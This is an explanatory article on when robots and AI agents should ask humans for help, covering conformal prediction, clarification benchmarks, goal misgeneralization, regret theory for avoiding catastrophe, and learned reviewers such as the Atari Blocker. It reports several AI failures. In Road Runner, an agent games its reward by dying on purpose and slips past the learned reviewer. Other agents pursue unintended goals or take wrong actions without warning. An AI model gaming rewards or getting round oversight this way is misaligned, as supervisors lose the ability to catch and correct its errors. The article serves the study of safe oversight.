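A budget fixes how often the robot asks for help. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, instead fixes how often the robot and its supervisor may fail, and the number of questions depends on that limit. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. The model lists four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. The system discards the options with low confidence. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and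 otherwise it asks a person.

The cut-off comes from a set of practice scenarios in which a person has marked the right answer. Suppose the hospital has nine of these and accepts a failure rate, ε, of 20%. In each scenario, the system records 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model rated the right answer poorly. In increasing order, the invented scores are:

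0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80.

With N scenarios, the rule uses the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.55. The robot therefore keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If the model gives "wait for the lift" 0.50 and "enter" 0.47, the robot keeps both and asks. If "wait" gets 0.90, the robot waits without asking.

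The right option is guaranteed to stay on the list with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is because the score of a tenth scenario, drawn in the same way as the other nine, is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth of the original nine. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, but a worse model leaves more options on the list, so the agent asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, the robot still met its target of 85%, but the share of scenarios in which it needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

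That 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. A particular set of nine could give lower coverage, and by Ren and colleagues' formula, the hospital could be 99% confident only that coverage is at least 46%. To correct for this, they use 400 scenarios and a stricter cut-off. For plans with several steps, they score each practice run by its worst step so that the guarantee covers the whole run.

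Very low failure rates require a lot of data. The position (N + 1)(1 − ε) cannot exceed N, so N must be at least 1/ε − 1. A 1% failure rate requires at least 99 scenarios, and a rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. With fewer, the robot has to keep every option and ask every time.

### When the guarantee lapses

The ranking argument works only if the new scenario comes from the same source as the practice ones. Suppose that in dim light the hospital robot mistakes a patient in the lift for a laundry cart, and gives "enter" a confidence of 0.93 and "wait" 0.04. Only "enter" remains on the list, so the robot enters without asking. If such scenes make up 2% of the practice scenarios, they fit within the 20% allowance, and the right option remains on the list in about 82% of the other scenes. If the robot then moves to the night shift with the same model and cut-off, and half the scenes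 there are like this, the right option remains in only 41% of cases.

Even without such a change, the guarantee counts all failures equally. A robot that meets an 85% target could still fail in every scenario that involves a patient, if those scenarios make up less than 15% of the total.

The guarantee also covers the robot and the person together. It assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In a test with a real robot arm sorting toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks against a target of 75%, but it asked for help in 92% of the trials. When Ren and colleagues made the robot take its top choice without asking, it completed 38%. If a hospital calibrates its robot this way and then removes the nurse, the guarantee no longer holds.

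### Newer rules for robots

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, the method in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), drops that assumption. The robot's policy proposes ten possible action sequences. A learned simulator predicts where each would lead, and a vision-language model describes the results in words and compares them with the instruction. Conformal prediction then narrows the list, which also contains "none of the above". If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and show it what to do.

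This saves effort because answering a question is easier than steering a robot arm. Yuan and colleagues measured the share of steps that needed a person:

| Task | Policy Steering | Human-gated | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin (real robot) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Insert a block (real robot) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulation) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

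Each question counts as one step, however long the person takes to answer, so the rates understate the interruptions. The advantage over human-gated training on the block task is also very small.

A less prominent result matters more for a handover. On 20 ambiguous instructions for the cup task, the robot initially succeeded on 13, rightly asked for help on five and chose a wrong action on two. After training on human corrections, it succeeded on 16, never asked for help and chose a wrong action on four. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a robot can succeed more often and ask less while also making more errors without warning. The test and calibration instructions came from the same set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rule works on unfamiliar requests.

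*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares the robot's current camera images and proposed movements with a memory of successful runs. A person takes over when two checks in a row find too little similarity in either the images or the movements. As in ThriftyDAgger, the thresholds for returning control to the robot are stricter, and the system calibrates them separately on successful demonstrations it has not trained on. Across seven two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel, the robot's average success rate without help rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds of corrections. When people decided when to switch, the rate reached 68.6%, and they spent more time in control, 180 seconds per task compared with 123.

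Tang and Zhi also tested the switching itself. They moved a box by 5 cm in ten runs so that the robot would miss its lid, and changed nothing in ten others. AutoIntervene called for help in all ten runs with the moved box and in none of the unchanged runs. LazyDAgger called for help in four of the runs with the moved box and, needlessly, in eight of the unchanged runs. A method based on novelty alone called for help in eight and nine, respectively.

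This is a very good result, but with only ten undisturbed runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 26%. The test also counted a call as valid up to three seconds after the failed grasp, which is early enough for a box lid but too late for a robot approaching a patient.

### When language-model agents ask

Software agents usually have no explicit threshold for asking the user a question. The language model decides whether to ask as it works, and tests from 2026 suggest that it often decides badly.

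*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. The study ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and tools. With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of runs and obeyed the task's restrictions in 98.7%. When the instructions left out the restrictions, the agents finished 77.5% but obeyed the missing restrictions in only 4.7%.

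A supervisor who approves each action enforces rules the agent was never told, by refusing actions that break them. Nobody does this after a handover, so marking the agent down for breaking those rules is reasonable, if a little harsh. Asking questions would not have helped much. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. An agent tends to stop when it lacks a goal, but it has no such reason to stop when only a restriction is missing.

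The harness affects how often an agent asks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that the same model asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. A developer who changes the harness needs to retest how often the agent asks, even if the model stays the same.

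An agent can ask often without asking useful questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users described tasks in their own words and often left out requirements. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out, and making GPT-6 Astra ask a question did not recover the lost performance. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions in software work can waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports both that its trained agent asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions and that its decision whether to ask was right for 84.0% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how often that decision was right.

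An agent can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions with incomplete instructions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average 50% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash asked in none. An agent that asks this late may already have done something it cannot undo. Newer models have since replaced all three.

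### Confident errors

All these rules depend on something looking unusual or uncertain. An agent that has learned the wrong goal may find nothing unusual at all.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developer didn't intend. The main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right.

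An agent can seem to do better than this because it sometimes runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent can also learn to follow a helper instead of pursuing the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several places in the right order, sometimes alongside a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner, a strategy that fails if the partner visits the places in the worst possible order.

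Trinh and colleagues tested whether asking for help could solve the CoinRun problem. They let an agent trained on the original game consult a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, and tested the first agent on 1,000 levels. They tried five measures of how uncertain the agent was about its action. All five did better than never asking, but the agent asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, where the level differed from training.

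Asking at random moments worked significantly better than all five measures. It also did about as well as the novelty detector, probably because random questions came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for asking directly on the changed game, which a developer could not normally do. The rule given the game's image made the agent ask at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal representation of the game made it ask less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). Training had led this second rule to trigger requests near ledges. These results suggest that the internal representation contained no information about the coin, so no warning signal computed from it could react to the coin.

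An ensemble would probably fail in the same way, since every policy in it would have trained with the coin on the right. A risk estimate might fail too, because it would have learned that reaching the right-hand wall means success. The hospital robot could make a similar mistake if the medicine cupboard was beside the nurses' desk on every ward where the robot trained. On a ward where the cupboard is in a locked room, it might leave the medicines at the desk while every signal stayed at its normal level.

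More varied training can prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But the developer has to know which feature to vary, and a hospital has thousands of possible features.

### Needless questions and missed ones

A lower threshold catches more errors but also produces more needless questions. The table uses invented figures for the hospital robot's 100,000 decisions, 200 of which are wrong. It assumes the signal is fairly good and ranks most of the errors near the top.

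| Share of decisions queried | Questions | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 850 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 180 | 20 | 4,820 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 200 | 0 | 99,800 |

At 1%, the robot catches one error for about every seven questions. The next 4,000 questions catch only 30 more errors, or one per 133 questions. At half a minute each, those questions take 33 hours of nurses' time, which is worthwhile only if catching an error saves more than about 67 minutes on average. Needless questions also add to approval fatigue, so the actual number of errors caught could fall.

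The robot is confident when it makes the last 20 errors, so the signal doesn't distinguish them from ordinary decisions. To be sure of catching them, the robot would have to ask about every decision. If it instead asked about 1,000 of the remaining 95,000 decisions at random, it would most likely find none of the 20. Random questions did work in CoinRun, where the agent's mistake affected whole levels and a question at almost any early moment could help.

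For the most harmful actions, the hospital can instead require the robot to ask whatever the signals show, for example before it enters any occupied lift. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* similarly recommends that software agents keep a person involved when they change systems that many others depend on. A fixed rule catches errors the robot is confident about, as long as it can tell that the lift is occupied. But the robot will ask just as often after a thousand correct decisions as on its first day.

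## Reducing the number of questions over time

Each robot has to need fewer answers as it learns before one person can look after many robots or leave them alone altogether. An agent becomes *self-sufficient* if the rate at which it asks questions falls towards zero as it keeps working. This is hard to achieve safely because the agent has to decide alone whenever it skips a question.

### A model in which mistakes are permanent

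Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces T decisions, or rounds, in a row. In each round it observes a situation x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks the supervisor and does what the supervisor would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe in that round, if none has happened yet. The chance of surviving every round is therefore the product of the payoffs:

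μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Most learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, so good rounds can make up for a bad one. Multiplying payoffs doesn't allow this, and small risks build up. At 50 runs a day with 100 decisions each, the hypothetical hospital robot makes a million decisions in 200 days. If each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%.

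*Regret* measures how much worse the agent does than the supervisor would have done. Here it is the supervisor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the agent's chance. If those chances are 0.99 and 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

Learning theorists are usually satisfied if the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to shrink to zero as T grows. This is possible even though the risk of a catastrophe can only build up during a run, because the agent knows T in advance and takes smaller risks in each round when the run is longer.

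The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the supervisor's answers. For example, a robot that squeezes past a bed without touching it doesn't find out whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

### Local generalization

An answer is useful later only if it also applies to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. Writing m(x) for what the supervisor would do in situation x, they assume that

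|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where L is a fixed number. In words, an agent in situation x that copies the supervisor's answer from situation x′ changes its risk by at most L times the distance between the two.

Suppose the hospital robot must decide whether to pass a bed in a corridor, and x is the width of the gap in metres. If L is 0.5 and the supervisor let the robot pass through a gap of 0.90 m, passing through a gap of 0.88 m adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

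One objection is that risk sometimes jumps between situations that seem similar. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity. They reply that a better description of the spots would place these two far apart. The agent doesn't need that description, only a way to calculate how far the present situation is from the nearest stored example.

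This is a fair reply, but it depends entirely on having a good distance measure. The CoinRun agent's internal representation apparently left out the coin, so a distance calculated from that representation would have put a level with a moved coin close to an ordinary one, and the agent would have copied the wrong answer without asking.

### Why similarity is not enough

An agent may be unable to become self-sufficient even with a perfect distance measure. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are environments in which the agent's regret approaches 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the supervisor would certainly have avoided.

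The proof constructs such an environment. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range is split into many equal sections. Within a section, one action is perfectly safe. The other is safe at the edges, but its payoff falls towards the middle as steeply as local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about other sections from an answer in one section.

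The agent has to guess in any section where it has never asked a question. With L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections contain no question. The agent guesses wrongly in about half of these, which affects about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's probability of surviving all 450,000 rounds is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

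In the proof, Plaut and colleagues choose a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, wrong guesses would do so little harm that the agent would survive with a probability of about 78% even if it guessed wrongly every time. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask in every section. A suitable number exists whenever the query rate goes to zero.

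The case in the proof is more contrived than any real hospital corridor, but it shows that an agent can stop asking questions only if the supervisor's rule is simple enough for an answer in one situation to determine what to do in distant ones.

### An algorithm that asks in two ways

Suppose the supervisor's rule is "pass if the gap is wider than some width w". The robot doesn't know w, but if the supervisor passes at 0.90 m, the robot can infer that the supervisor would pass at every wider gap. The *VC dimension* is a standard measure of how simple a set of possible policies is. It is the largest number of situations for which every combination of answers is given by some policy in the set. For these width rules it is 1, because no rule passes at one gap and waits at a wider one. In the environment from the proof, it equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

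Plaut and colleagues show that both the total regret and the query rate can go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the supervisor's possible policies must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition.

For two possible actions, the agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates every policy the supervisor might have, and gives each the same weight. It then does the following in each round:

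1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the supervisor and reduces the weight of the candidates that disagree with the answer.
2. If it doesn't ask, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that candidate proposes.
3. It finds the nearest stored example in which the supervisor chose that same action.
4. If even this example is further away than a set limit, the agent asks, follows the answer and stores it.
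5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The first two steps are a version of *Hedge*, a standard method for learning which of several candidates to trust. They limit how often the agent differs from the supervisor. The distance check limits the harm each mistake can do, because local generalization caps the added risk at L times the distance to the example. The example must involve the same action, so if the robot proposes to pass a bed, an example where the supervisor waited at a nearly identical gap is not evidence that passing is safe.

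The distance check serves the same purpose as the novelty detectors in robot-gated systems. Frye and Feige's agents, which paused in unfamiliar places, used a similar idea. The random questions test the agent in situations that look familiar, which a novelty detector cannot do.

### Ten dimensions are already too many

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Here n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers are needed to describe a situation.

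Over a million rounds with one dimension, such as the width of the gap, the agent asks T^(5/6) = 100,000 questions, or 10% of rounds, and its regret is T^(−1/3) = 0.01. Most of these questions come from asking at random with a probability of 0.1, and the distance check contributes only about 10,000. The distance limit is 0.0001, so with L = 1 each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, which gives 0.01 in total.

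With ten dimensions, the agent asks a question in about 72% of rounds (T^(41/42) questions), and its regret is about 0.52. It makes only about two mistakes, but the distance limit is now 0.27, so each mistake could add as much as 0.27 to the risk. A tighter limit would require too many examples. Placing examples 0.1 apart takes about ten along a line of length 1, but about ten billion in a ten-dimensional cube.

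Plaut and colleagues prove somewhat different bounds in the 2025 paper, where questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and regret as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, the two versions compare as follows:

| Version | Dimensions | Rounds with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2025 | 1 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 2024 | 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 2025 | 10 | 53% | 0.53 |

The newer version asks fewer questions but has slightly more regret. Neither is much use with ten dimensions. With a regret of 0.52, the agent could cause a catastrophe in about half the cases where the supervisor would have avoided one, and it would still ask about most of its decisions. Under the 2024 bounds, the agent would need 10^42 rounds to get down to asking in 10% of rounds with a regret of 0.01.

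A hospital robot's camera image contains far more than ten numbers, although a much shorter description might capture what matters for safety. Real agents may also do much better than these bounds, which cover the worst case and an agent that starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n. They expect starting with recorded examples to help a lot, since the agent would no longer have to explore the whole space by asking. The hospital has such examples from its 1,000 supervised runs, but nobody can yet calculate from the theory how many questions they would save.

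### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

A robot that stays in its charging bay never hits a patient but delivers nothing. The 2024 model also compares the agent and the supervisor on the same sequence of situations. If the robot has driven into an isolation ward, the model compares its actions with what the supervisor would do from there, even though the supervisor would never have gone in.

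The 2025 paper removes both limitations. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the supervisor from the same place, run them separately, and define regret as the difference in their total reward. In the "Heaven or Hell" puzzle, an agent that enters Hell misses nearly all the reward that a supervisor in Heaven collects. Some earlier definitions would have counted that agent as a success, because every action is equally bad once it is in Hell.

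The proof has three steps:

1. Take an ordinary learning method that receives the right answer in every round, and let it ask at random instead, learning only from those answers.
2. Add the distance check, which turns this into a method that avoids catastrophes.
3. Show that any method with the catastrophe guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the supervisor.

In the third step, Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that track which states the agent is likely to reach. They can do this because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the catastrophe guarantee holds for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. The guarantee then implies that the agent stays close to the states the supervisor would have reached, where the supervisor's answers are worth copying.

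The total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the regret from the catastrophe model, with that regret measured as a sum instead of a product. If each round is worth at most 1, the agent loses about 32,000 in reward over a million rounds in one dimension, or 0.03 per round. In ten dimensions it loses about 0.53 per round, so the result has the same problem with rich environments. The result is still an advance because it covers unlimited numbers of states, irreversible actions and an agent that nobody resets.

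### The Bayesian route

Other researchers replace the distance measure with beliefs. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as it learns. It can then ask the human a question when the hypotheses it still considers plausible disagree.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a supervisor. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the supervisor assigns to it, and asks the supervisor with the remaining probability. For example, if one model of the supervisor at an occupied lift assigns 0.9 to "wait" and 0.1 to "enter", and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the agent waits with probability 0.6, enters with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If any plausible model assigns zero probability to an action, the agent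 never takes that action without asking.

Cohen and colleagues prove that questions become rarer over time, and that events which would be unlikely with the supervisor acting have a limited probability when the agent acts. In their toy example, the agent imitates a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and a client leaves if the choices stop matching their taste. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked 487 questions on average and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps involved a recommendation, so the agent asked about roughly 4% of its recommendations. This is encouraging, but the agent only had to learn 12 numbers with three possible values each, and the true values were among those it considered.

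*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that pursues reward and so can do better than its supervisor, which an imitator cannot be expected to do. The agent collects the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. It asks the supervisor when following the supervisor might earn clearly more than this plan, or when the plan's worst-case reward is zero. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the supervisor would, and its probability of asking goes to zero.

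Cohen and Hutter's safety guarantee is unusual because nobody has to list the bad outcomes. If an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. For the proof, they imagine a copy of the real world that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the copy from the real world, so the agent can't rule it out. With the copy among its worst cases, the agent expects no reward from any plan that causes the event, so it chooses another plan or asks for help.

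The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent gave the twin at the start. If w is one in a million, β has to be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%. An agent that pessimistic has to consider a huge number of models, and would presumably keep asking questions for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter don't prove a limit on how long, and nobody could compute the agent's beliefs for a realistic environment. The protection also ends once an event has a precedent, so if the supervisor once knocks over a drip stand, the guarantee no longer stops the robot from doing the same.

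*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains firmer numbers by assuming a finite list of hypotheses, states and actions. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the supervisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the supervisor act. The supervisor must never enter a trap but has to choose the best action only occasionally, so the agent can end up doing better than the supervisor.

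If γ is the discount on future reward, the agent's horizon, the number of future steps that matter to it, is roughly 1/(1 − γ). The bound on the number of questions grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon of a million steps gives about 32 before constants, which are large. The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by 1,000.

These Bayesian results avoid the need to cover a ten-dimensional space, but they have other limitations. Kosoy's result requires a short list of possible worlds. Cohen and Hutter allow an enormous list, but nobody can run the resulting agent.

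### What a hospital would have to provide

All these guarantees depend on a good supervisor. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the supervisor, so if the supervisor survives with probability 0.90, an agent with a regret of 0.01 may survive with probability only 0.89. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no supervisor who is almost always safe.

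The supervisor also has to choose the action, not just approve one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions they would never carry out themselves. A nurse who would never leave a trolley across a fire door might still click "yes" when the robot proposes a route that ends there. Approval prompts, the most common form of supervision for software agents, are therefore weaker than the supervision most of this theory assumes, and reviewer fatigue weakens them further.

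The agent's list of candidate policies or worlds must also include the right one. Plaut and colleagues require the supervisor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows. As with cloning, this requirement fails if the supervisor relies on something the agent can't sense. Their agent also needs exact distances, which they compare to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, and nobody has such a detector.

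The most serious assumption for a handover is that somebody always answers the agent's questions. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, the agent asks random questions with the same probability p in every round, and p is smaller only if the agent plans for a longer run. With one dimension, going from one million to 64 million rounds halves the query rate, but the total number of questions still rises 32-fold. Cohen and colleagues say of their imitator that "the training never ends". Kosoy's bound limits the total number of questions over an endless run, so they probably stop at some point, but only because a finite list of hypotheses eventually runs out of relevant disagreements.

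A self-sufficient agent in this sense needs less of a supervisor's time, which could let one nurse supervise many robots. The nurse should still be available to answer, because the remaining questions tend to come from unfamiliar situations, where a wrong guess may do the most harm. None of the guarantees covers an agent that asks and gets no reply.

### Reducing the supervisor's share of control

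Practical methods often reduce supervision on a schedule. Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019), in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, blend the two sets of controls:

action = k × (supervisor's action) + (1 − k) × (agent's action).

The weight k on the supervisor's action starts near 1 and shrinks towards zero. Blending the two actions is smoother than switching control back and forth as in DAgger, but the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If the supervisor would steer left around a bed and the robot would steer right, an equal blend sends the robot straight into it.

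Lowering k changes the blended action even if the supervisor and the agent both choose the same actions as before. If the supervisor chooses 10 and the agent chooses 20, a k of 0.5 gives 15, but a k of 0.4 gives 16. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second network, the *pioneer*, in advance for the next value of k. In this example it would learn to choose about 18.3, which keeps the blend at 15. The pioneer replaces the agent's network when k drops.

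They tested this on a simulated lunar lander, with an earlier control program as the supervisor. They cut k by 6% every four episodes, which brought it below 1% after 300 episodes. Performance stayed much steadier with the pioneer than without it, when performance fell sharply once k was below 0.47, which would have been after about 50 episodes. The method also improved on a poor supervisor, which alone crashed 54 times in 300 episodes and landed successfully 30 times. The blended controller crashed 23 times and landed successfully 37 times.

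Twenty-three crashes are acceptable in a simulation, but a hospital would need a better reason to reduce supervision than the completion of four more episodes. Zhang and colleagues' general algorithm is more sensible because it lowers k only after the controller reaches a target score. However, it lowers k by the same amount everywhere, so the robot loses help at occupied lifts as quickly as in empty corridors.

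### Learning where to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the agent learn where it still needs help. The method leaves the agent's original policy unchanged and adds a layer that decides, at each step, whether to act or ask. At the same moment, the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

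Because the reward is the same, any switch from asking to acting alone that benefits the agent also benefits the human. This is true almost by definition, and it depends on a person having correctly specified which actions are unsafe. The penalty also has to be large enough. Overman and Bayati show that it is sufficient if it exceeds

(cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ) × η),

where η is the lowest probability with which any unsafe policy causes a violation. If the costs are 0.1 each, γ is 0.99 and η is 1%, the penalty must exceed 2,000. Rarer dangers need larger penalties, or skipping the question can look like a bargain.

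In a gridworld, researchers put lava across a route the agent had already learned. The simulated human knew only how to avoid the lava and otherwise corrected the agent at random. During training, violations fell from about 15% to zero. The rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% of steps to 28.2%, so the agent still needed help at the end.

The second test used tasks for software agents. In one, the user wants everyone invited to a party by email to be able to open a smart lock from 8 pm, but doesn't say when their access should end. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters trained on 114 tasks, one playing the agent and the other the human, and were then tested on 30 new ones. In each of ten training runs, the agent asked in at least 97.9% of risky states. It asked in 3.9% of safe states on average, though the rate reached 19.3% in one run.

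A hospital would want this pattern, with questions concentrated where they matter. But the test made risky states easier to recognise than they would be in practice. At the smart lock, the agent's prompt stated that the user had given no end time, and its instructions were to ask whenever a task was underspecified. The agents in Huang and colleagues' tests had to notice such gaps themselves and often failed to. The test's "human" was also a model that learned alongside the agent. It oversaw almost every risky state, which real reviewers might not do.

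Under the rules of the game, if the agent asks after the human has left, its original action goes ahead unchanged. In the smart-lock task, the two risky decisions would then cause a violation with probabilities of 80% and 75%, so the agent would get through both safely only 5% of the time, even if it asked at the right moments.

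## Handing the human's review to a trained model

When no person is available to check an agent's actions, a second model, called a *learned reviewer*, can approve or block them instead. The agent still counts as unsupervised. A learned reviewer can check each action in seconds and doesn't get tired, so the main question is how many dangerous actions it misses compared with the person it replaces.

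### A program that learned to block actions in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained models to review agents that were learning to play three Atari games. They wanted each agent to learn by trial and error without ever making certain mistakes, which they defined as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

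The method has four steps:

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The system records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learns to predict the person's decision from these records.
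3. The researchers make the Blocker cautious enough to miss nothing in the records, even if it also blocks some harmless actions.
4. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With this method, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the agents still died, but the rate fell from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

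The Blocker has to stay in place even after the agent has learned the game. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were heavily penalized for each catastrophe but never blocked, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent attempted catastrophic actions much less often when the researchers stopped it from learning further. A clean record under a reviewer is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do without one, at least while the agent is still learning.

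Road Runner also shows that a trained reviewer can fail long after the person has left. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent happened on a way of dying that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

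The agent itself causes this kind of distribution shift. The Blocker learned from the agent's actions as a beginner, but later had to judge it as a skilled player that stood to gain reward from any mistake the Blocker made. In Pong, where the catastrophe was simple, the same Blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

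### Safer agents make the reviewer harder to train

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one action, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of actions the person has to watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

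ρ was low only because an untrained agent frequently attempts catastrophes. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting examples would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from.

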